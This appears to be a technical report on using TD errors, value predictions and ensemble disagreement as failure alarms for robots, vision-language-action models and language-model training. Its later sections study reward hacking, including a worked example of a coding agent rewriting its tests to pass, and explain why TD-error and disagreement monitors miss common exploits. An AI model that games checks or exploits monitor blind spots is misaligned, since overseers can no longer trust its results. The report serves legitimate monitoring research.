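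A value function predicts future reward, but the same learning rule can be used to predict other signals. A function that does this is called a *general value function*. For example, one can predict how much battery current a robot will draw over the next second or so if it keeps turning. In *Developing a predictive approach to knowledge*, White (2015) trained thousands of these functions on mobile robots. One robot updated 2,500 of them in 91 milliseconds, within its 100-millisecond cycle. Each function has its own TD error, which the robot can keep computing after deployment because the calculation requires only sensor readings and no reward.

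White turns these errors into a measure of surprise, called unexpected error:

unexpected error = |recent average of δ| / (usual spread of δ + ε)

The recent average gives more weight to the latest errors. The usual spread is the standard deviation of δ over the whole run, and the small constant ε prevents division by zero.

Suppose the usual spread is 1 and each new error gets a weight of 0.1 in the average. A single error of 5 raises the score to 0.5, which then fades, while ten such errors in a row raise it to about 3.3. In the earlier lottery example, the errors of +10 and −10 largely cancel, so the score averages about 0.2 even though |δ| is always 10. As long as successive steps are similar, the average therefore removes much of the randomness and comes closer to the Bellman error. But a single large error, which may be the only warning of a fall, raises the score only slightly.

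White first computed the score from the log of a robot circling a pen. After more than an hour of learning, the robot stalled in front of a light, which saturated one of its sensors. The score for that sensor's prediction had been low, but it rose sharply when the robot stalled and fell only as the prediction adapted to the new situation.

A second experiment, which first appeared in a 2014 workshop paper by White, Modayil and Sutton, used the unexpected error to change the robot's behavior. A small wheeled robot, the iRobot Create, learned to predict how soon it would bump into something if it drove forward, and how much battery current it would draw if it rotated. After several minutes of learning, White paused the robot and put a five-pound load on its back. The unexpected error rose sharply for the current prediction but hardly changed for the bump prediction. The robot followed a rule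 to practice whichever behavior had an unexpected error above 0.2, so it rotated on the spot until the unexpected error fell below that level. The unexpected error soon spiked again, and the robot rotated again for a shorter time.

The measure detected a physical change and identified which prediction it had made inaccurate. But the load was harmless, and the robot investigated the surprise instead of avoiding it. White chose the threshold by trial and error and did not count false alarms. The score also falls when a problem lasts, either because the prediction adapts or because the usual spread of the errors grows, so an alarm based on it would eventually stop even if the robot were still overloaded.

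### Broken sensors, and how far to trust a prediction

Günther, Ady and colleagues (2019), in *Examining the Use of Temporal-Difference Incremental Delta-Bar-Delta*, used learning rates instead of prediction errors to look for faults. They worked with a prosthetic arm whose state has 108 dimensions, and their method learns a separate learning rate for each input feature. A feature's learning rate grows when recent corrections to its weight all go in the same direction, because one larger step would have been more efficient. It shrinks when the corrections keep reversing, because the feature is probably contributing noise.

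Günther and colleagues report that the learned rates showed patterns typical of sensors that freeze or start to produce noise. Like White's score, this method uses the signs of successive errors, which |δ| discards. It can also point to the faulty input, whereas a TD error shows only that some prediction went wrong. A broken sensor is not always dangerous, but an operator would want to know about it before trusting any other alarm that depends on that sensor.

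Alex Kearney, one of the researchers on that study, has argued elsewhere that a prediction can have a low error and still be useless. For example, several of the predictions made by White's robot concerned quantities that never changed, such as the current of one motor, and White had to leave them out of the accuracy figures. A constant is easy to predict, but the prediction contains no information about the robot's situation. A robot could therefore make thousands of accurate predictions without any of them concerning the hazard in front of it.

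A low error can also come from lack of experience, if the robot has not yet been anywhere that would test the prediction. Sherstan, White and colleagues (2016), in *Introspective Agents*, propose that an agent should judge each prediction by several measures of confidence:

- how often it has visited the state
- how large it expects the TD error to be
- how much the predicted quantity varies

The agent can learn all three as further general value functions.

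Their example is a robot in a grid of nine squares that predicts the color of the walls. It spends most of its time in the upper left, where the upper wall keeps changing color and the left wall hardly changes. Its prediction for the upper wall has a large error despite many visits, so the cause is probably chance. Its prediction for the left wall has a small error after many visits, so it can be trusted. In squares that the robot has rarely visited, it should trust neither prediction. Two simple measures, the size of the error and the number of visits, together distinguish ignorance from chance, which |δ| alone cannot do.

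Sherstan and colleagues suggest that in a safe environment low confidence is an opportunity to learn, but in a dangerous one it may be a reason to proceed carefully or not at all. Their position paper does not test this proposal on a robot.

### Predicting the collision itself

A robot can also predict the harmful event directly. Günther and colleagues describe an experiment by Modayil and Sutton in which a robot with few sensors learned to predict collisions. The robot took evasive action when the predicted value, rather than the prediction error, was high enough, and this reduced the strain on its motors.

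Kahn and colleagues (2017) added ensemble disagreement to this approach by training several collision predictors and having a vehicle slow down where their predictions disagreed. Slowing down suits an uncertain signal because a false alarm delays the trip a little instead of ending it, and a collision that still happens is at a lower speed. Because the predictors disagree only about collisions, a freshly painted wall should slow the vehicle only if it makes them unsure whether the vehicle will hit something. The vehicle would not slow down for an obstacle that all the predictors missed, which is a limitation of any ensemble.

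### Robots run by large models

A vision-language-action model is a large pretrained model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) reports that such models succeed at 80 to 90 percent of tasks they were trained on, but only 30 to 60 percent of new ones. An alarm for these robots therefore has to work on tasks with no recorded failures.

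Gu and colleagues studied the internal features of one of these models, which are the numbers in its last layer before it outputs an action. They found that the features fell into a common region when the robot was failing, even across different tasks. In one run, the features entered this region after the robot dropped a pot. The researchers trained a small network on recorded runs, labeled only as successes or failures, to compute a failure score from the features.

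*Conformal prediction*, a statistical method, sets the alarm threshold using the scores of past successful runs. An engineer chooses a false-alarm rate α, and the method computes a threshold that can vary during a run. With α = 0.1, at least 90 percent of new successful runs should stay below the threshold from start to finish. This holds only if the new runs are statistically like the old ones, and runs of a new task may not be. The guarantee does not limit how many failures the alarm misses.

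Across four simulated test settings, the two versions of the detector averaged AUROCs of 0.78 and 0.77 on new tasks. The closest alternative, which compares distances to stored features from successes and failures, averaged 0.74. Random network distillation dropped from 0.75 on familiar tasks to 0.66 on new ones. Another measure of distance from stored features dropped from 0.88 to 0.53 in one setting. Gu and colleagues explain that such methods treat anything unfamiliar as a failure, but a general-purpose robot regularly meets unfamiliar tasks it can do.

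### Training the alarm with temporal-difference errors

Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, ask what an ideal success predictor would output partway through a run. Let hₜ be everything recorded up to step t, f(hₜ) the predicted probability of success, and Y the outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. They score the predictor by

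sequential Brier score at step t = E[(f(hₜ) − Y)²]

where E is the average over runs. If the prediction at step 10 is 0.8 in a run that succeeds and 0.3 in one that fails, the score is (0.04 + 0.09)/2 = 0.065. Lower is better.

To see which predictor minimizes this score, take all the runs that share the same history and suppose a fraction p of them succeed. A prediction f then has an average squared error of

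p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term does not depend on f, so the best prediction is f = p. If the only reward is 1 for success at the end, and there is no discounting, p is also the expected future reward. The best success predictor is therefore the value function of the robot's policy. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues prove a version of this result for general rewards, in which the best prediction is the reward so far plus the expected future reward.

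The two terms again separate ignorance, (f − p)², from chance, p(1 − p). The ignorance term is the squared value error, which agents usually cannot measure. With labeled outcomes, we can compare the value errors of different predictors, because p(1 − p) is the same for all predictors that see the same history. A low Brier score is therefore better evidence of accurate values than a low Bellman error, in which large value errors can cancel.

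The link to value functions also suggests a way to train the predictor. For each recorded run with T steps, the training loss is

loss = Σ (f(hₜ) − f⁻(hₜ₊₁))² + (f(h_T) − Y)²

The sum covers every step before the last, and f⁻ is a slightly older copy of the predictor that stays fixed between periodic updates. Since there is no reward before the end, each difference in the sum is a TD error apart from its sign.

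Suppose a failed run has predictions of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, and the older copy gives the same values. The TD errors are −0.1, −0.3 and −0.2, and the loss is 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.14. Gu and colleagues' method instead pushes all three predictions towards the final outcome, which treats the first step as a failure even if the robot was still doing well. The TD loss only requires the first prediction to match the second, which also reflects successful runs that passed through similar situations.

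The robot uses the TD error only during training. Afterwards, the alarm sounds when 1 − f(hₜ) exceeds a conformal threshold, so a low predicted value f(hₜ) signals danger.

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues tested the predictor on four vision-language-action models: OpenVLA, UniVLA, π0 and π0-FAST. Some of the data came from LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, and the rest from two real robot arms. In LIBERO, a successful run ends when the task is done but a failed one continues until time runs out, so the alarm has more time to go off in failed runs. To remove this advantage, the team compared runs of each task only up to the length of the shortest one.

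The table shows the AUROC on new tasks for recurrent networks, which have a memory of earlier steps. "Outcome" means training every step on the final outcome with cross-entropy loss, and "TD" means training with the loss above. The last two columns use only the probabilities that the model gives to its possible actions or action codes, and π0 does not produce these probabilities.

| Model and robot | Features, outcome | Features, TD | Probabilities, outcome | Probabilities, TD |
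|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, LIBERO | 0.650 | 0.829 | – | – |
| π0-FAST, Franka arm | 0.567 | 0.684 | 0.533 | 0.574 |
| OpenVLA, WidowX arm | 0.700 | 0.708 | 0.671 | 0.730 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 0.859 | 0.855 | 0.825 | 0.834 |
| UniVLA, LIBERO | 0.681 | 0.643 | 0.544 | 0.702 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.690 | 0.651 | 0.723 | 0.727 |

With internal features, TD training helped a great deal in two settings, made little difference in two and hurt in two. With action probabilities, it helped in all five settings, though sometimes only slightly. The largest gain was for π0, but the TD result there was only 0.024 above the best alternative, a simpler network without memory that reached 0.805 with outcome training. TD training lowered the AUROC of these simpler networks in all six settings.

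A lack of memory may explain this pattern. A network that sees only the current features may confuse two situations with different histories. TD training passes such mistakes to earlier steps because it relies on the prediction at the next step, while outcome training does not. The experiments did not test this explanation.

TD training improved the Brier score more consistently, in five of the six settings for recurrent networks with internal features. For OpenVLA on LIBERO, the Brier score improved from 0.255 to 0.218 while the AUROC fell. This can happen because the AUROC depends only on how a detector ranks the runs, so halving every predicted probability would change the Brier score but not the AUROC. An alarm depends mainly on the ranking, so better-calibrated probabilities do not guarantee a better alarm.

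The results for action probabilities also depend on training with outcomes of some kind. Untrained summaries of these probabilities, such as their average, mostly did little better than guessing. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues point out that a robot may be very unsure whether to open or close its empty gripper, although the choice doesn't affect the task.

The predictor did not transfer to a different robot. After training on OpenVLA in LIBERO, it had an AUROC of 0.537 and a Brier score of 0.413 on the WidowX arm. Always predicting 0.5 would have given a Brier score of 0.25.

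The predicted value can also guide the robot before anything goes wrong. In simulation, Francis-Meretzki and colleagues sampled ten actions at each step, simulated the result of each, and chose the one with the highest predicted success. On three new tasks, OpenVLA succeeded in 55 percent of runs with the TD-trained predictor and in 50 percent with the outcome-trained one. Both rates were higher than the unguided model's. A real robot would need a good forward model to predict the result of each action.

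### A low value or a falling one

An alarm on the TD error would behave differently from an alarm on the value. When a robot drops a pot, its predicted success might fall from 0.8 to 0.1 in one step. The TD error would be −0.7 and then return to about 0 while the robot was still failing, whereas an alarm on the value would stay on. If the prediction slid from 0.9 to 0.1 over 80 steps, each TD error would be only −0.01, too small for a practical threshold, but the value would still end up low. A hopeless task whose predicted success is 0.1 from the start would never produce a large TD error.

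The known cliff in the earlier example also has a low value and no error. Neither alarm detects the unseen trap, where the learned value is wrong but consistent with the values of neighboring states. For robots with a well-trained success predictor, the value is therefore the more natural alarm, and the main uncertainty is whether the predictor is right in new situations. None of these studies measured how well the TD error would do, but researchers could use the recorded runs to find out, by taking the largest single drop in predicted success in each run and computing its AUROC.

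Sudden changes may be more useful for finding when a failure began. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, use them for this purpose. Their detector learns from whole runs labeled as successes or failures, and its training has two goals:

1. The highest failure score in a failed run should exceed the highest score in a successful run by a set margin.
2. Within a failed run, the average score after the sharpest one-step rise should exceed the average before it by another margin.

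A robot that picks up a carrot correctly and then misses the bowl can have low failure scores during the pickup. The score rose most sharply near the point where GPT-5.2, a language model, marked the start of the failure from video of the run. If the failure score were 1 minus a value function, this rise would be the largest negative TD error in the run. But Park and colleagues do not train the score as a value function, and their alarm depends on the score's level.

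The table shows balanced accuracy on LIBERO, at thresholds set by conformal prediction. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, so guessing gives 0.5. "Action entropy" measures how much the model's proposed actions vary when it samples several for the same situation.

| Detector | OpenVLA, familiar tasks | OpenVLA, new tasks | π0, familiar tasks | π0, new tasks |
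|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from stored features | 0.670 | 0.513 | 0.788 | 0.634 |
| Random network distillation | 0.526 | 0.509 | 0.706 | 0.520 |
| Action entropy | 0.607 | 0.604 | 0.672 | 0.609 |
| Gu and colleagues, network without memory | 0.823 | 0.775 | 0.870 | 0.801 |
| Park and colleagues | 0.852 | 0.834 | 0.885 | 0.892 |

On two sets of new tasks with a real robot arm, their detector scored 0.914 and 0.972, compared with 0.797 and 0.878 for the network of Gu and colleagues. When they gave every step the label of its run without changing anything else, accuracy on LIBERO fell by about 19 percentage points. They did not compare their detector with one trained on TD errors, which is another way to address the same labeling problem.

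### Detectors that have never seen a failure

Recording failures takes time and can damage the robot. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, avoid this with two signals that need no failed runs:

- *Unfamiliar features.* The first signal measures how far the model's internal features are from those in its training data, allowing for how much each feature normally varies and how the features vary together.
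- *Inconsistent plans.* These models plan a series of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again. The second signal measures how much the new plan differs from the unused part of the old one, relative to the robot's speed. It is averaged over time because a single change of plan is often harmless.

The alarm sounds if either signal exceeds its threshold. Together they add between 1 and 3 milliseconds to each planning step.

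Seligmann and colleagues tested two models on six real tasks, with about 80 runs each, and measured the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of failures caught. The combined detector scored between 0.63 and 1.00. The plan signal alone often scored as high or higher, especially when failing robots moved jerkily. The feature signal tended to react sooner and was better at catching robots that kept repeating the same failed movement. On a large simulated benchmark, combining the two signals made alarms come considerably earlier for one model but not for the other.

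The method of Römer and colleagues (2025) also needs no examples of failure. It combines random network distillation on the robot's observations with action entropy. Seligmann and colleagues tested action entropy alone, sampling 32 actions per step, which was too slow for real-time control. On the simulated benchmark, action entropy averaged 0.82 and 0.73 for the two models, compared with 0.94 and 0.72 for Seligmann and colleagues' own combined detector. Neither these results nor those of Park and colleagues show how well the full method would do.

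The novelty detectors in Park and colleagues' table did badly on new tasks even though they also had access to failed runs. Seligmann and colleagues got better results partly because they first adapted each model to the tasks, so unfamiliar features were more likely to mean trouble. Their detector can still miss a robot that confidently stops too early or ignores its instructions, because its features and plans both look normal. They warn that the detector offers no formal guarantee and should not be the only protection for people near a robot.

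### Task failure and danger

All the detectors for vision-language-action models are designed to predict whether the robot will complete its task. Of the four meanings of danger in the first section, task failure is closest to low expected reward. Even a perfect failure detector would flag a robot that misses a cup and harmlessly waits for time to run out, but would not flag one that knocks over a kettle on the way to putting the cup in the right place.

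Some failures can cause physical harm, such as jerky, inconsistent movement that hurts someone nearby or a dropped dish that breaks. But the labels in these studies record only success or failure, so the accuracy figures do not show whether a detector is better or worse at catching harmful failures than other failures.

If the label Y were 1 for a run without damage and 0 otherwise, the loss used by Francis-Meretzki and colleagues would train a model to predict the probability of avoiding damage. As with the risk functions described earlier, training it would require recordings of accidents, which are harder to collect than recordings of failed tasks.

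Accidents are also rarer than failures. In Park and colleagues' simulated tests, the robots failed between 16 and 60 percent of the time. If only 1 run in 100 ended in an accident, then, as in the earlier calculations, most alarms could be false even with the same detection and false-alarm rates.

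## Evidence from large language models

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After teaching a model to imitate existing text, developers often use reinforcement learning to improve it at tasks such as mathematics, programming and operating a computer. Some of these reinforcement learning methods include a critic, so the signals in this report have direct counterparts in text generation.

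### TD errors over text

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual set-up, in which the state is the prompt plus all the text so far and the action is the next token. The reward is zero until the response is complete, when a checker typically gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With γ = 1, the usual choice, the value of a state is the probability of success, as in the robot tests. The TD error is therefore the change in the predicted probability of success at every token before the last, and the final reward minus the last prediction at the last token.

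Suppose a critic predicts a 0.8 chance that a model will solve an equation. The model then drops a minus sign and the prediction falls to 0.3, so the TD error δ is −0.5. If the prediction stays at 0.3 until the model gives a wrong answer, the last TD error is −0.3. The errors add up to −0.8, the difference between the outcome and the first prediction. If the model instead corrects the sign and gives the right answer, the last error is +0.7 and the sum is +0.2.

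Adding a given token to a given text always produces the same new text, so the environment contributes no randomness. If the value function is correct, δ measures how much the model's choice of token helped or hurt, which researchers call the token's advantage. After deployment, an operator can compute δ for every token except the last without measuring any reward, because the earlier rewards are zero by design.

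Agents that use tools bring randomness back, since the same command can produce different outputs. Their text alternates between their own commands and the tools' replies. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, found that computing TD errors across the start of a reply adds noise, because the agent does not write the reply. They skip the reply and compare the last token of one command with the first token of the next:

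δ = r + γV(start of next command) − V(end of this command)

The later value still depends on what the tool returned. If a failed software test lowers predicted success from 0.8 to 0.3, the whole drop appears in this one TD error.

### Whether there is a critic

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) was the main method in early work on training language models from human feedback. It uses a critic, which is usually a second language model with a new output layer that produces a single number. Kazemnejad and colleagues report that, for a model with 7 billion parameters, storing and training the critic takes 112 GB of memory.

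Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has no critic. The model generates several responses to the same prompt, and the advantage of each response is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of four responses are correct, with a reward of 1 for correct responses and 0 for wrong ones, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the correct responses get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. Every token in a response gets the same advantage. GRPO therefore makes no value predictions partway through a response, so it produces no TD errors.

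Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) report in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* that open-source developers largely abandoned critics after DeepSeek-R1 did well with GRPO. The developers wanted to save memory and simplify training, and they found the critics' estimates unreliable.

Critics have since partly come back into use. Wei and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO generally did better when each update used few responses, and GRPO caught up as the number grew. In one comparison, where agents learned to carry out tasks in a computer terminal, PPO with 128 attempts per update matched GRPO with 512 and used about 91 hours of GPU time instead of 342. With 2,048 attempts per update, the two methods performed equally well and GRPO used less compute.

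This favors critics for long agent tasks, where each attempt takes a lot of compute. Hou and colleagues' single-rollout method, which uses a critic and one attempt per prompt, helped train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters. *Li²SAO* (2026) notes that the method depends on a pretrained critic that is not public. A version without that critic did worse than GRPO on reasoning tasks but better on agent tasks. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) reports that a carefully designed critic with one response per prompt matched or exceeded group-based methods. These results all come from openly documented training, so they don't show whether the leading closed models were trained with critics.

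A critic that works well in training may be useless as a monitor after deployment, because it may rely on information that nobody has for a user's new request. Wei and colleagues gave their critics information the policy could not see, such as a reference solution or the hidden tests that decide the reward.

An operator without a critic can estimate the value of a partial text by having the model continue it several times and counting how often it succeeds. Kazemnejad and colleagues do this in training, with nine continuations from each reasoning step. The method requires a way to check the answers and the ability to return to an earlier state. An operator can do this when the model only produces text, but not after an agent has done something it can't undo, such as sending an email.

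### How accurate the critics are

Kazemnejad and colleagues tested the accuracy of critics on partial solutions to mathematics problems. They ran 256 continuations from each partial solution and treated the share of correct answers as its true value. At best, only about 65 percent of the predictions for their largest model were within 0.05 of the true value, even though their critics looked well trained by a standard measure, explaining 70 to 90 percent of the variance in outcomes. The critic often rated hopeless states as promising, and its errors grew as the solutions got longer.

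Another test measured how often the critic picked the best of five possible next steps. For most of the training, it did little better than the 20 percent expected by chance. A critic can explain most of the variance in outcomes by separating easy problems from hard ones. But a TD error compares two points in the same response, so it depends on the kind of distinction that this critic made badly.

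*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) traced some critic errors to how developers initialize and train critics. Developers often initialize a critic from a reward model, a network trained to score complete responses, which tends to give lower scores to text that breaks off earlier. The critic therefore predicts more success as the response gets longer, which produces positive TD errors even when the model has made no progress. These errors add up, so early tokens seem better than they are, and the model learns to write shorter answers.

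The final reward also had little effect on the critic's targets for early tokens. PPO often multiplies the weight of later TD errors by a factor λ, typically 0.95, for each token of distance. The target for a token 100 positions before the end therefore includes only 0.6 percent of the final reward, and at 1,000 positions it includes practically none. Yuan and colleagues pretrained the critic on responses from a fixed policy and set λ to 1 for the critic's targets. On problems from a high-school mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 5.6 percent with ordinary PPO to 41.9 percent with both changes. GRPO scored 35.8 percent.

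With λ = 1, however, the critic's target at every token is the final outcome, and this creates a different difficulty for an alarm. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, show that the average squared error over a response splits into two parts:

average of (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + average of (vₜ − v̄)²

Here vₜ is the prediction at token t, v̄ is the average prediction and R is the outcome. The last term is the variance of the predictions within the response. If the predictions are 0.8 and 0.3 and the answer is wrong, the total is 0.365, of which the variance contributes 0.0625. Training therefore pushes the critic towards making the same prediction throughout a response. With unlimited data and a flexible enough critic, the true values would still minimize the average loss, as they do for the robots' success predictors. In practice, neighboring states share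 almost all their text, so thousands of similar updates strengthen this tendency.

Li and colleagues compared a critic's predictions at intermediate points in a response with the success rates of at least 128 continuations from each point. The true chance of success often changed sharply from one point to the next, while the critic's prediction barely moved and sometimes moved the wrong way. They call this *value flattening*. During training, the critic got better at telling successful responses from failed ones, but its predictions varied less within each response. An alarm based on δ would therefore get worse even as the critic appeared to improve.

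One remedy is to train the critic at only three or four well-separated points in each response. This reduced the squared error by 36 percent at the point 30 percent of the way through a response, by 11 percent at the 60 percent point and by 21 percent at the 90 percent point. The average mathematics score of a 4-billion-parameter model rose from 37.6 to 45.6 percent.

Larger critics do not necessarily estimate values more accurately. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to estimate the values of one fixed policy. The error was similar at every size and varied sharply between repeated runs. They argue that some values are too hard to compute in a single pass through a network. They propose a *generative critic*, which writes out its reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10.

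The table shows the mean squared error of both kinds of critic after training on the first dataset.

| Test problems | Difference from training | Ordinary critic | Generative critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, mathematics | None | 0.067 | 0.053 |
| MATH500, easier mathematics | Mild | 0.131 | 0.080 |
| AIME 2024, harder mathematics | Moderate | 0.052 | 0.025 |
| GPQA, science questions | High | 0.058 | 0.030 |

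In one example, the generative critic's estimate fell from 0.6 to 0.1 when the model wrongly dismissed a valid solution. The ordinary critic's estimates at the same points were misleading. The generative critic picked the best of eight possible next steps 33 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the ordinary critic and 12.5 percent for random guessing.

Even the generative critic would make a noisy alarm. Its mean squared error of 0.053 corresponds to a typical error of 0.23 per prediction. If errors at successive points were independent and normally distributed, the difference between them would have a standard deviation of about 0.33, and about 6 percent of harmless steps would show a false drop of 0.5 or more.

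A capable general model does not necessarily predict success well without training either. When Shan and colleagues asked GPT-5 to estimate the chance of success, its mean squared error was 0.129, compared with 0.051 for the trained 8-billion-parameter critic. Judging whether a solution is right so far is a different task from predicting whether a particular model will finish it.

### Disagreement among reward models

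When no automatic checker exists, developers often train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses and use its score as the reward. The policy can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, so the score keeps rising while the actual quality of the responses falls. Researchers call this over-optimization and have tried to limit it with ensembles of reward models.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compares three ways to combine reward models' scores: take the mean, take the lowest score, or subtract a penalty for variance from the mean. A larger "gold" reward model stood in for human judgment. In one set of tests, a language model wrote many responses and kept the one with the highest combined score. The last two methods showed no over-optimization in these tests, but the mean did when 25 percent of the training labels were wrong. When the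 language model was instead trained with PPO, the last two methods reduced over-optimization, but eliminating it also required a small penalty for moving away from the starting model.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules are limits or approximations of one formula:

effective reward = −β log E[exp(−r/β)]

E is the average over the possible rewards r, and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If two reward models give scores of 2 and 0 and β = 1, the effective reward is about 0.57, between the lowest score and the mean. It approaches the mean as β grows and the lowest score as β shrinks toward zero. If both models give 2, the effective reward is 2 for any β, even if the response is worthless.

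*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) compared ensembles of reward models that were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members differed only in the final training on human choices. The separately pretrained ensembles worked better, and both kinds outperformed a single reward model. But some exploits survived in every ensemble because all the members made similar errors, which is the problem the earlier algebra describes.

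Pretraining each ensemble member separately takes a lot of compute, and much of the later work has looked for ways to make members differ using less. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews several designs, including members that share most of a network, members that differ only in small added sets of weights, and a single model made by averaging the weights of several. According to the review, ensembles with small added sets of weights limited reward hacking better than those whose members differed only in the last layer.

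*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a more direct 2022 test of disagreement as an error signal. Gleave and Irving trained ensembles of language reward models on resampled data and found that disagreement between members was only weakly related to error. Choosing new training examples by disagreement was no better than choosing them at random. They attribute this partly to all the members starting from the same language model.

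### Disagreement among critics

Researchers have also used disagreement among critics in language-model training, but to encourage exploration. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, gave a PPO critic several output heads, each trained on a random part of the data. The standard deviation of the heads' predictions becomes a bonus, which they add to the advantage:

new advantage = A + ω × min(|A|/κ, α × standard deviation)

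A is the ordinary advantage, ω and α set the size of the bonus, and κ caps it at a fraction of |A|. With κ ≥ 1 and ω ≤ κ, the bonus cannot turn a penalty into a reward.

On four mathematics benchmarks, ordinary PPO averaged 46.5 percent. Using two heads barely changed the average (46.6 percent), while using 4, 8 and 16 heads raised it to 48.5, 48.1 and 48.6 percent. Training every head on all the data worked about as well as training each head on half of it, just as the masks made little difference in the bootstrapped DQN.

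The spread among the critic's heads fell steadily during training and was smaller on the training problems than on new mathematics problems or science questions from GPQA. This is evidence that the spread can indicate when input is unfamiliar to a language model's critic. Dai and colleagues did not test whether it also predicts harmful actions or errors in the critic's value estimates.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) instead uses value disagreement as a caution signal, giving less weight to rewards where an ensemble of value functions disagrees or where human labels conflict. This cut reward hacking by up to 93.6 percent in simple decision tasks and simulated robots, not in language models.

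### When the exploit is what the critic expects

The main objection to using these signals on language models is that a value function learns to predict the reward it receives, not the result that the developers wanted. Once an agent regularly exploits a faulty reward, the value function predicts the reward from the exploit correctly and the TD error disappears. The members of an ensemble trained on the same rewards will also agree with each other.

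Take a coding agent that earns 1 if a program passes its tests. Honest work succeeds 40 percent of the time, but the agent can also rewrite the tests, which always works. If the agent rewrites the tests in a fraction p of its attempts, the correct value before it chooses is p + 0.4(1 − p). Rewriting the tests raises the value to 1, so at that step

δ = 1 − [p + 0.4(1 − p)] = 0.6(1 − p)

| Share of attempts that rewrite the tests | Value before the choice | δ when the agent rewrites them |
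|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.406 | +0.594 |
| 20% | 0.520 | +0.480 |
| 50% | 0.700 | +0.300 |
| 99% | 0.994 | +0.006 |

The signal is weakest when the exploit is most common. It is also positive every time the model uses the exploit, so an alarm that responds only to outcomes worse than predicted would never detect it. When the model uses the exploit 99 percent of the time, honest work would trigger the alarm, because giving up the exploit lowers the value from 0.994 to 0.4.

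The problem also occurs without a critic. In GRPO, if every response in a group uses the exploit, they all get the same reward, so every advantage is zero.

Training a model to maximize a critic's value can lead it to exploit the critic's errors. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) describes an experiment that used the continuous value of a frozen, trained critic as the only reward. The model's performance rose above that of ordinary PPO and then fell back. One likely explanation is that the policy had begun to exploit the critic's errors. When the critic's value was reduced to a yes-or-no reward, performance matched that of ordinary PPO.

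### Surprise at the first discovery

The exploit must still have produced positive TD errors when the agent first found it, and a monitor that watched training could look for them. In the example, the first successful rewrite earns a reward of 1 when the value function predicted 0.4, so the TD errors over that attempt add up to +0.6. PPO calculates advantages from TD errors and reinforces actions with positive advantages, so the agent learns the exploit partly from these positive errors.

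But an honest success from the same starting point also adds up to +0.6. The timing might help, since the value estimate of a critic that had learned about the exploit would jump when the agent edited the tests. But the first time this happens, the critic has not been trained on such edits, so the prediction error may appear only when the tests pass. Honest progress can also cause a sudden jump. In one example from Kazemnejad and colleagues, a single correct insight raised the chance of solving a problem so much that the model always succeeded afterwards.

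GRPO has the same ambiguity. If only one response in a group of eight passes the tests, its advantage is about +2.6 (0.875/0.331), whether the model solved the problem or rewrote the tests.

Studies of how reward hacking develops give the reply limited support. *SimHack* (2026) describes how reinforcement learning can find an initially rare exploit and rapidly amplify it. The paper defines the onset of hacking as the first training step where at least half of the sampled attempts exploit the reward. By that point in the example above, δ has fallen from about +0.6 to +0.3, so a monitor would have to catch the exploit while it was still rare.

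Models may discover how to cheat in stages. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) followed models that could rewrite the tests for their own code and found three phases. The models first tried to cheat and failed, then went back to solving the problems properly, and later cheated successfully. A failed attempt to cheat ends with a reward of 0, so its TD errors add up to a negative number, and the first phase would therefore look like ordinary failure to solve the problem.

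*From Rebound to Remedy* identifies cheating from the model's internal activity rather than from the surprise. It uses that activity to calculate a score for shortcuts and reduces the advantage of responses that score high. This stops the large advantage from reinforcing the exploit.

*Pessimism's Paradox* tracked disagreement among three reward models while a policy learned to exploit them, and compared three starting policies. Average disagreement was 1.80, 2.03 and 2.09, and the total damage from hacking, by the paper's own measure, was 31, 43 and 146. Policies with more disagreement also had more damage, but damage more than tripled from the second policy to the third while disagreement rose by only 3 percent, so it would be hard to separate those two with a fixed alarm threshold.

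These figures are weak evidence in either direction. They come from only three policies, and the paper describes the correlation between disagreement and hacking over time only in words such as "moderate" and "highest". It also defines the damage as measured reward minus true performance, yet interprets mostly negative gaps as a sign that the measured reward is too high.

None of these studies recorded a critic's values before, during and after a model discovered an exploit. The reply is sound as an argument about learning, but nobody has shown that a monitor could distinguish prediction errors caused by cheating from those caused by legitimate success.

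### Monitors for language agents

A literature search found no tests of TD error or value disagreement as a monitor of harmful behavior in language agents. Such a test would need a critic, a record of the critic's value estimates throughout each attempt, and independent labels for harmful actions. It should also compare exploits with honest successes that were equally unexpected, because otherwise a high AUROC might show only that the signal detects success.

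The closest existing monitors read a model's internal activity. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders, networks that break this activity into simpler features, and trains small classifiers on those features to score each token. Signs of reward hacking often appeared in the internal activity before the final output. The tests covered one reward-hacking benchmark and a limited range of models.

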